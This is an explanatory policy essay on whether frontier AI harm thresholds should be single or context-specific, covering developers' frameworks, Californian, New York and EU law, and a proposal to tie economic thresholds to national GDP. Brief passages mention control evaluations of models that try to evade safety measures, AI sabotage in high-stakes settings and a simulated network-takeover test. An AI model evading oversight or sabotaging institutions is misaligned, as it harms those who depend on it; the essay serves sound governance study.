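# A Single or a Context-Specific Harm Threshold for Frontier AI Evaluations

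## What a harm threshold is and where context enters it

A harm threshold is the amount of loss, measured in deaths, injuries or money, at which an outcome is severe enough to govern decisions about an AI model. The term is used in the governance of frontier AI, which means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test these models for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. To act on the results, someone must first decide how large and how likely a loss has to be before a model needs stronger safeguards or stays unreleased.

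Developers offer frontier models worldwide, but hospitals, banks, power grids and governments protect some people much better than others. A single threshold could apply everywhere, perhaps set according to the risk to the least protected people. Or each context could have its own threshold, where "context" means the conditions in which people use a model or feel its effects: country, language, sector, institutions and kind of user. Few authors have framed the choice this way. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Much of the remaining argument comes from work on other subjects.

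### What an evaluation measures

Ireri and colleagues describe safety evaluations as tests that work backward from a possible path to harm to find the failures that would allow it. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and most thresholds are defined in terms of capability. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and control evaluations check whether safety measures hold when a model tries to evade them.

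Folkerts and colleagues set AI agents to take over a simulated corporate network in a 32-step attack, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, with a tenth of the budget that later models had. Two models released in April 2026 did better. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 in the more recent of its two reported evaluations. These completion rates are for one network and one budget, and a larger budget raises them. They don't measure who would attack whom or how well the victim would cope. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls capabilities sources of risk and reserves the word "risk" for what happens when capabilities combine with attackers and targets.

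An "if-then" rule links a model's evaluation score to a decision about the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm when released without further safeguards. The second determines whether the developer may release the model or train it further with those safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a recent use of such a rule. The company judged that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra therefore became the first model to reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework, which meant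 that it required stronger safeguards.

### From a size of loss to a limit on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to explain why the line should lie at that ability and not at a lower one. It draws on older industries that state openly how much risk they accept. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

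Koessler and colleagues treat a risk threshold as a combination of the size of a loss and its likelihood. The size needs its own name because developers often specify a loss without specifying its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of zero for a fully quantitative risk tolerance because the framework attaches no probability to any specific risk, although it counts thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as severe harm.

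A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers added safeguards. It is a proxy for a risk threshold, used because testers can measure ability far more reliably than risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists capability thresholds as the most common type in developers' frameworks, but notes that used alone they may miss contextual factors that change a system's effect on society.

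To derive a capability threshold, Koessler and colleagues start from the loss and the tolerated probability. The next step is a risk model, a map of the routes by which an ability could lead to that loss. From the map one estimates how probable the loss becomes as ability rises, and reads off the ability at which the estimate reaches the tolerated level. They give these steps in words. In symbols, with a subscript for context added, let $H_c$ be the loss that counts as severe in context $c$, and $T_c$ the yearly probability of it that people there tolerate. Let $P_c(k, H)$ be the yearly probability of a loss of at least $H$ that a model of ability $k$ adds in that context. If $P_c$ rises steadily with ability, the capability threshold $K_c$ is the solution of

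$$P_c(K_c, H_c) = T_c.$$

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues prefer this measure wherever AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is difficult, since it might include today's AI systems or leave them out. If it includes competitors' models, each developer can excuse its own release by pointing to the others. The Frontier Model Forum calls the resulting gradual increase in risk "risk creep". Fixing the baseline at one date avoids this, but it may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed.

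Koessler and colleagues argued that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for this calculation to determine capability thresholds, so risk thresholds should only inform where those are set. Murray and colleagues (2025) have since filled in part of the chain with a six-step method in which experts translate benchmark scores into the frequency, success rate and damage of particular attacks. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the state of the art in such modelling.

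Anterola and colleagues provide the most explicit follow-up. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI assistance. The result is an expected, or average, harm, so it treats a certain loss of $1 billion the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. A limit on the probability of very large losses would distinguish between the two. Their cyber figures show how strongly the permitted exposure depends on the chosen loss limit. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, keeping added damage below $1 billion a year would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and a $500 million limit would mean cutting it to 0.74%.

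They present these inputs as illustrative guesses, and the capability threshold they propose does not depend on them. So even the fullest attempt to derive a capability limit from a tolerated loss does not complete the last step. The proposed threshold begins where a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, and they justify it by the jump from no completions to some. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too thin to set any number.

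### Three places where context enters

Risk management normally begins with context. Following the international standards, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) puts a system's intended use, operating conditions, and social and political setting before any analysis of risk. In the equation above, context can enter through $H_c$, $P_c$ or $T_c$, and people can agree on two of these while disagreeing about the third.

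**Context affects which losses count as severe.** A loss that one government can cover by borrowing may ruin another. Ireri and colleagues therefore propose measuring economic loss as a share of national output. For deaths, they keep a nearly uniform threshold, close to the figure in company frameworks.

How probable that loss is for a given ability depends on what disaster research calls hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is the source of danger. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* includes social and economic weakness as well as physical. Exposure is the extent to which people and systems are in the hazard's reach. Ireri and colleagues illustrate these terms with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955 and used much the same method everywhere. It succeeded in many regions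 and failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but public health systems were weaker and the affected areas were large. With frontier AI, the hazard might be a criminal with a capable model, the vulnerability a hospital without backup systems, and the exposure the number of patients who depend on it.

Developers have worked out this part of the chain least. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely it was to do so. A capability threshold can also contain an unstated assumption about the victim. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability refers to attacks on hardened targets, so a model that could defeat only weakly defended systems would fall below it, even if many hospitals and utilities in some countries run on such systems.

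Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The most lenient limit is British and covers the transport of dangerous substances, while the strictest is Swiss and covers fixed installations and tunnels, so the gap reflects the kind of activity as well as the country. Many regulators have settled on the same limit for the risk to a single individual, one in a million a year. Limits can also vary within a country. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A place that stands to gain more from a technology may also reasonably accept more risk from it.

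The scope of a limit also affects its level. When American regulators replaced three separate limits for rocket launches, each 30 in a million, with a single limit, they set it at one in 10,000, roughly the sum. Likewise, a limit meant for the whole world cannot be applied unchanged to each country. If a hundred countries each tolerate a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and the catastrophes are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about one in a hundred.

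A hypothetical example shows how the three factors combine. Suppose capability comes in levels, and each level multiplies the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people by ten. At level 1, that probability is one in a million in a well-protected country and one in 100,000 in a poorly protected one. Events that kill at least 100 people are ten times as likely as events that kill at least 1,000.

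| Country | Loss that counts as severe | Tolerated yearly probability | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | Level 3 |
| Poorly protected | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | Level 2 |
| Poorly protected, counts smaller losses | 100 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | Level 1 |
| Poorly protected, tolerates less | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | Level 1 |
| Poorly protected, tolerates more | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | Level 3 |

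The top two rows share every value judgement, but their capability thresholds differ by one level because the facts differ. A uniform threshold for losses can therefore be combined with local estimates of probability. The top and bottom rows have the same capability threshold, although the two countries disagree about both the danger and how much of it to accept. Someone who looks only at capability thresholds cannot tell these cases apart, and much disagreement comes from confusing them. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum holds that governments across jurisdictions generally acknowledge the extreme risks in developers' frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. That is a fair reason for a shared list of severe losses, but it does not show that a given model makes those losses equally likely everywhere.

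### The options

A common threshold is one level applied in every context. Its main attraction is comparability, which means that a result has the same meaning in two contexts, so people can rank models and places. With a single threshold on a single test, regulators in Nairobi and London can read the same score and reach the same verdict. This requires a shared measure. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

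Even with a perfect measure of capability, a common capability threshold leaves some contexts at greater risk than others. In the invented case, using the values in the second row, a common threshold at level 3 exposes the poorly protected country to ten times the probability of harm it tolerates.

A most-vulnerable-context threshold is a common threshold low enough to keep risk acceptable where people are least protected. Formally it is the lowest of the capability thresholds that the contexts would each require:

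$$K^{*} = \min_c K_c.$$

Under this rule, both countries in the top two rows of the table get a threshold of level 2. This preserves comparability, but the threshold responds only to conditions in the place that sets the minimum, so every better-protected context gets a stricter threshold than its own circumstances require. The place that sets the minimum may also vary by hazard. A country with weak hospitals and few networked systems could set it for biology but not for cyber. The name fits the formula only if every country uses the same severe loss and the same tolerated probability. Otherwise, the lowest threshold may belong to the most cautious country, which need not be the most vulnerable.

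Context-specific thresholds give each context its own $K_c$. They respond fully to local conditions, and if the contexts share $H$ and $T$, a pass means the same level of risk in each. However, they don't give a common verdict on a model. The same score can pass in one country and fail in another, and outsiders must understand the local risk model to know why. Where protection differs, a regulator can hold either ability or risk equal across contexts, but not both.

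Mixed approaches fix some elements for everyone and leave others open. Contexts could share the same severe loss and tolerated probability but estimate $P_c$ locally, or they could share a test and a minimum standard that each may make stricter. Anterola and colleagues propose the second arrangement for companies, but they do not address whether it would work between countries.

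## The thresholds in force and whose losses they count

OpenAI and Anthropic each apply one set of thresholds to everyone their models reach, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have added their own definitions, so a single model can be subject to several definitions of severe harm at once. The definitions that include a monetary figure range from $1 billion to hundreds of billions. All of them describe the severe loss $H$ in the earlier equation, but none gives a number for the tolerated probability $T$.

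### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar threshold but did not specify a number of people, referring only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

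This definition matters most when OpenAI decides which abilities to track. An ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet them, and now handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. As a result, the framework has no capability threshold for persuasion in any country, including those where a manipulated election could lead to violence.

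For the abilities that remain, OpenAI describes likelihood in words. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it presents a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards do so, and OpenAI's top management makes the final decision.

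OpenAI is revising this framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed Astra's approach to the Critical cyber level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it still cited the Preparedness Framework and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, describes changes to the company's procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model enters each new stage.

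In May 2026 OpenAI also adopted a much lower harm level for legal purposes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI says its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently because the older one reflects the company's own evolving practice, which sometimes goes beyond the law. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

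Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the older level is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses. If the tolerated probability stayed the same, the lower harm level should produce a lower capability threshold, as in the earlier example.

OpenAI has not lowered its capability thresholds to match the lower figure in the legal definition. The top cyber tier in the compliance document repeats the older framework's Critical level almost word for word, including its reference to hardened targets. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI may tolerate a higher probability of smaller disasters, in which case the same capability threshold could suit both definitions. More likely, OpenAI set the capability levels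 first and did not change them in response to the legal definition. It has not published a probability, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, the lower figure does not close the gap for weakly defended hospitals and utilities.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars for it. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in this policy and deals with the legal thresholds in separate compliance documents.

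Anthropic's policy comes closest to specifying the size of a harm in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. An outbreak that killed 20,000 people in one country would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but fall far short of Anthropic's COVID-19 standard. Anthropic's separate threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

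Anthropic also weighs risks against benefits. It says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Worldwide benefits can exceed worldwide costs even when one country bears much of the risk and another gets most of the benefit. The report does not have to compare who gains and who loses.

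Anthropic (2026) describes the February 2026 version of its policy as a comprehensive rewrite. The company had previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also wants countries to harmonize their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

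*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives the rewrite a mixed assessment. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company will not keep, and it expects the new reports to increase transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

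Both companies can now take competitors' models into account. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk others already pose. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

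The word "overall" matters because existing risk varies from place to place. Suppose a competitor's unsafe model is widely used in the United States but performs poorly in Swahili. A second model with weak safeguards might add little risk in the United States but a good deal in Tanzania. A single worldwide estimate could hide that difference.

In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the capability levels for weapons and cyberattack refer to additional expected harm at a "severe" scale, also without saying how many deaths or dollars that means. Expected harm takes likelihood into account, so the rule is closer in form to a risk threshold than OpenAI's definition is, but the framework gives no figure for probability either.

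### The levels in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident involving certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's compliance document describes the casualties only as "fatalities", which leaves out the seriously injured.

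The definition does not mention where the victims live, so on paper 51 deaths in Lagos count the same as 51 in Los Angeles. But the same destruction usually costs fewer dollars in a poorer country, so it is less likely to reach a fixed dollar threshold. Ireri and colleagues object that losses below such a threshold can still ruin a small economy.

The single-incident rule also affects whose losses count. If criminals used a model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 small banks over a year, the total loss would be $2 billion, but none of the thefts would come near the threshold if a regulator treated each as a separate incident. One attack on a large bank could cross it. The limit to property matters too, because a clinic's closure may harm patients' health without destroying much property.

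New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments rewrote the act to follow California's model.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without numbers. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the other definitions, this one refers to a territory. Read literally, it would cover a disaster in Kenya only if the underlying risk also had a significant impact on the EU market.

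| Source | People harmed | Money lost | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Harm immediate or impossible to remedy |
| OpenAI, compliance document | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Single incident |
| Anthropic | No number | No number | COVID-19 as yardstick for new weapons |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | No number | "Severe" scale |
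| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident, certain conduct |
| New York, 2025 text | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | Later amendments follow California |
| EU AI Act | No number | No number | Significant impact on the Union market |

Every number in the table is absolute. None of them changes with a country's population, income or ability to recover.

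The laws also largely let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The statutory threshold determines which risks a developer must address, but not how probable those risks may become before the developer has to withhold a model.

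The EU goes further in procedure. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code's acceptance criteria, a signatory chooses its own measurable risk tiers, which it must base on what models can do and may supplement with estimates of risk. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

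OpenAI, for example, says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But its published criteria contain no maximum probability. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, which could in principle include release in a country with weaker defenses. For harmful manipulation, which includes election interference, it describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand.

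### What companies did with "deployment contexts"

Governments and companies agreed in 2024 that thresholds could take context into account. At the AI Seoul Summit that May, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. A note to the commitments lists "deployment contexts" among the possible bases for those thresholds, alongside model capabilities, risk estimates and safeguards. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which governments adopted at the same summit, also includes deployment contexts among the possible criteria for assessing risk, but neither text requires anyone to use them.

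Companies have mostly taken context to mean the conditions of access to a model. OpenAI assesses the likelihood of severe harm "in the context of deployment". It may need a new assessment if it publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that let others run and modify the model. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should also try retraining the model as an attacker might. Limiting access to trusted users can count as a safeguard. OpenAI now divides deployment into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and asks at each stage whether the protections suit the model's capabilities and access.

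Context in this sense affects the decision about safeguards more than it affects the capability threshold. A model that reaches the High cyber level has reached it in every deployment, but OpenAI may find the risk low enough for a small group of vetted customers and too high for the public.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on the context in which a model is used. Its table of thresholds has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings. Whether a model crosses this threshold depends on its abilities, how heavily people rely on it, and its access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside major AI companies and later perhaps in governments. The same model could therefore need stronger protections in a government ministry than in a school.

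That threshold is context-specific in a sense, but it varies by institution and use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds do not vary with a country's hospitals, power grid or emergency services. The two companies describe attackers in some detail. For instance, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The companies describe victims much less, apart from OpenAI's references to hardened and reasonably hardened targets, so their frameworks specify what disaster researchers call the hazard but little of what they call vulnerability.

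### How few companies state a tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI published in December 2025, shows how common these omissions are. The researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

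The researchers acknowledge that the scores involve subjective judgement. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's compliance document, but neither supplies the missing number. Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the task. Even a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest such score among the four areas assessed.

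*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that without an explicit risk tolerance, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, so outsiders have little to examine and can't easily see when the company has lowered its standards. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which invites the "risk creep" described earlier.

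Because of the same omission, no one can check how well a common threshold protects a particular country. Malawi's health ministry, for example, could estimate the probability that a model would contribute to 1,000 deaths there, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure to compare it with.

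## The case for a separate threshold in each context

Ireri and colleagues ask developers to replace fixed dollar thresholds with a share of each country's output. They don't ask for a separate capability threshold in each country, or for a model to be allowed in one country and barred in another. But both would follow from their definition of harm if the tolerated probability stayed the same, because a lower $H_c$ means a lower capability threshold. The full case for context-specific thresholds is therefore partly a reconstruction, which combines their definition with other writers' arguments about disaster relief and public institutions.

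### What counts as critical harm

Ireri and colleagues define critical harm as the grave injury or death of thousands of people, or economic loss and damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. Their threshold for deaths and injuries has two tiers. The primary tier is thousands of people over months, because they expect AI to cause harm over months more often than in single incidents. The second is hundreds of people within weeks, because the same harm is harder to cope with when it happens in a shorter time.

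They calibrated these numbers against four episodes of political violence. In November 2020, during the Tigray War in Ethiopia, attacks in the town of Axum killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours. Boko Haram fighters reportedly killed between 150 and 2,000 people in five days in the Nigerian town of Baga. Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis of 2010 led to at least 3,000 deaths in five months, and Burundi's political crisis of 2015 led to an estimated 700 to 1,000 deaths within a year.

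Burundi's crisis seems to fall below both tiers. Spread evenly, 1,000 deaths a year is about 19 a week, so the crisis would qualify only if hundreds of people died within a few weeks of each other. Ireri and colleagues don't say whether it qualifies. The shorter definition they finally recommend to evaluators also omits the tier for hundreds of deaths, so it would exclude Axum if used alone.

All four episodes are killings in political or armed conflict. None is an epidemic, a failed power grid or a banking collapse, although weak infrastructure is a large part of their case for African evaluations. The resulting threshold for deaths is also close to OpenAI's, so the African examples change little in that part of the definition.

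California's threshold is stricter than theirs in some cases and looser in others. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold of 50 but not theirs. The Ivorian crisis meets their threshold but might never reach California's, which counts only harm from a single incident.

### The tests of amplification and suddenness

A danger that could cause critical harm must pass two more tests before Ireri and colleagues call it a severe AI risk. The first is amplification, which means that the harm would reach the threshold only because of frontier AI. They adapt this from the "but-for" test that courts use to decide whether someone's conduct caused an injury. They made the test strict so that evaluators focus on dangers mainly caused by AI.

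The second test is suddenness. The harm must seem discontinuous with earlier events. Under this test, 1,000 deaths over a decade would count as a societal impact of AI, which calls for different methods. The assumption is that people can manage slow harm more easily and recover from it.

The amplification test is stricter than a measure of marginal risk. Suppose a militia would have killed 2,000 people without AI and kills 5,000 with it. The model added 3,000 deaths, but the attack would have reached "thousands" anyway, so on a strict reading the test excludes it. Such exclusions are most likely where mass violence is already common, which is awkward for a framework meant to protect vulnerable places. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that, because they focus on how AI worsens existing dangers, they offer no method for entirely new ones.

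### Five percent of national output

Ireri and colleagues base their financial threshold on whether a country could recover from the loss. They chose 5% of GDP as low enough that recovery is likely but high enough to exclude lesser losses, and they accept that the exact level is debatable. They object to company thresholds of hundreds of billions of dollars because almost no African country could recover from such a loss. They attribute that figure to both OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic's current policy contains no such number.

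The main example given for separate thresholds is a disaster that costs $200 billion. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so the loss would be about 150% of a year's output. It would exhaust the country's $10 billion in foreign reserves, put its currency at risk of collapse and probably require an international bailout lasting decades. In the United Kingdom, with a GDP of about $3.6 trillion, the same loss would be about 6% of a year's output. The British government could spend its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the remaining $25 billion, and insurance would cover a significant part of the damage.

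A threshold of 5% of GDP is $180 billion in Britain and $6.5 billion in Kenya. The $200 billion disaster would therefore count as critical in both countries, but a $10 billion loss would count as critical only in Kenya.

The argument is most persuasive for very small economies. São Tomé and Príncipe has a GDP of about $822 million, the lowest in Africa, so its threshold would be about $41 million, which Ireri and colleagues round to $40 million. California's $1 billion threshold is larger than the country's GDP, and a $200 billion threshold is more than 240 times its GDP. A disaster confined to São Tomé and Príncipe could destroy much of the economy without reaching either threshold. Under either one, even a perfect estimate of probability would show almost no economic risk there.

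The table below applies the 5% rule to economies of different sizes. The comparisons are simple arithmetic and do not come from Ireri and colleagues. The last column uses $200 billion, a low reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

| Economy | Yearly output | 5% of output | Against California's $1 billion | Against OpenAI's $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | Stricter | Stricter |
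| Hypothetical country | $20 billion | $1 billion | Equal | Stricter |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | Looser | Stricter |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | Looser | Slightly stricter |
| United States | Over $20 trillion | Over $1 trillion | Looser | Looser |

The relative rule, 5% of GDP, is stricter than California's threshold only for economies smaller than $20 billion. Kenya's threshold would be six and a half times California's, even though Ireri and colleagues use Kenya to show that existing thresholds are too high. They address their recommendation to companies, and the rule would protect Kenya much better than OpenAI's own framework does. But they also cite California and New York as a precedent for adjusting thresholds to context, and both states chose fixed dollar amounts lower than 5% of Kenya's GDP.

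The rule is very lenient for the largest economies. In the United States, 5% of GDP is well over $1 trillion, so a cyberattack that caused $900 billion in damage would not count as critical. Worldwide losses could also fall below the threshold. If a failure cost every country 4% of its output, no country would reach its threshold, although the total would be several trillion dollars.

A simple repair is to use whichever threshold is lower. If $Y_c$ is a country's yearly output and $F$ is a fixed amount, the severe loss becomes

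$$H_c = \min(F,\ 0.05\,Y_c).$$

The fixed amount would also apply to the total loss worldwide. If $F$ is $1 billion, São Tomé and Príncipe keeps its $41 million threshold, but every economy above $20 billion has the same $1 billion threshold, so context matters only for the smallest economies. If $F$ is $200 billion, Kenya and the United Kingdom keep their separate thresholds, and only the very largest economies reach the cap.

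Neither version helps a poor region of a large country. For example, a province that produces 3% of a $3 trillion economy, or $90 billion a year, could lose a full year's output without reaching the national threshold of $150 billion. If the province were independent, its threshold would be $4.5 billion, even though the people and the damage would be the same.

GDP is also a rough guide to whether a country can recover. A loss at the 5% threshold would equal about two-thirds of Kenya's foreign reserves and slightly more than all of Britain's. Britain would still recover more easily because it can borrow more cheaply and has more insurance. Two countries with the same GDP but very different debts would get the same threshold.

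### Why deaths might stay absolute

Ireri and colleagues justify a relative threshold for money by the ability to recover, but they don't defend keeping deaths absolute.

There is a reasonable defence for treating deaths and financial losses differently. A death is as great a loss to the person who dies in a large country as in a small one, whereas the harm from losing a dollar depends on how much money someone has left. Scaling the death threshold to population would also make it unacceptably high in large countries. If the threshold were 2,000 deaths in a country of 200,000 people, or 1% of the population, it would be 2 million deaths in a country of 200 million.

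But this defence does not support total GDP as the basis for the monetary threshold. If a lost dollar hurts poorer people more, the threshold should depend on income per person. A country of 100 million people who each produce $1,300 a year has a GDP of $130 billion and a threshold of $6.5 billion. A country of 1 million people who each produce $50,000 a year has a GDP of $50 billion and a threshold of $2.5 billion. A $3 billion loss would therefore count as critical in the rich country but not in the poor one.

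A state's ability to recover is a better reason to use total GDP, but that reason applies to deaths too. Losing 500 people, including many nurses and officials, could cripple the government of a small island state but barely affect Nigeria's. One could instead call a disaster severe if it kills very many people or exceeds what the state can recover from. Combining an absolute threshold for deaths with a threshold for financial losses relative to GDP roughly fits that view, though it would still miss the island state's 500 deaths.

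### How aid organizations define an emergency

Aid organizations have used both fixed and relative thresholds for deaths. They usually measure the crude mortality rate, the number of deaths per 10,000 people per day. Sphere (2018), whose handbook sets minimum standards for humanitarian work, treats a doubling of the local baseline rate as a significant public health emergency. If the baseline is unknown, it uses a fixed threshold of more than 1 death per 10,000 people per day, or more than 2 per 10,000 children under five per day.

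Both rules account for population. In a camp of 20,000 people, three deaths a day would exceed the fixed rate. Over five months, that would be about 450 deaths, too few and too spread out to reach either tier that Ireri and colleagues propose.

The fixed rate has become more lenient over time. UNHCR's *Mortality surveillance threshold* (2025), guidance from the UN refugee agency, traces the rate to 1985 and notes that it is now four times the average in sub-Saharan Africa because baseline mortality has fallen. UNHCR therefore uses a doubling of the baseline or a threshold chosen in advance for the particular context.

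Weissman's *Mortality emergency threshold* describes a problem with using the fixed rate in Maiduguri, Nigeria, in 2015. More than a million villagers had fled to the city to escape violence by Boko Haram and the Nigerian army. A survey in its suburbs for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) found a death rate of 0.41 among displaced people and 0.19 among residents. Both were below the fixed threshold of 1, so MSF's headquarters found the results reassuring and used them to justify reducing its work that December. Its field teams objected. Measured against the residents' rate, the displaced people were already in an emergency.

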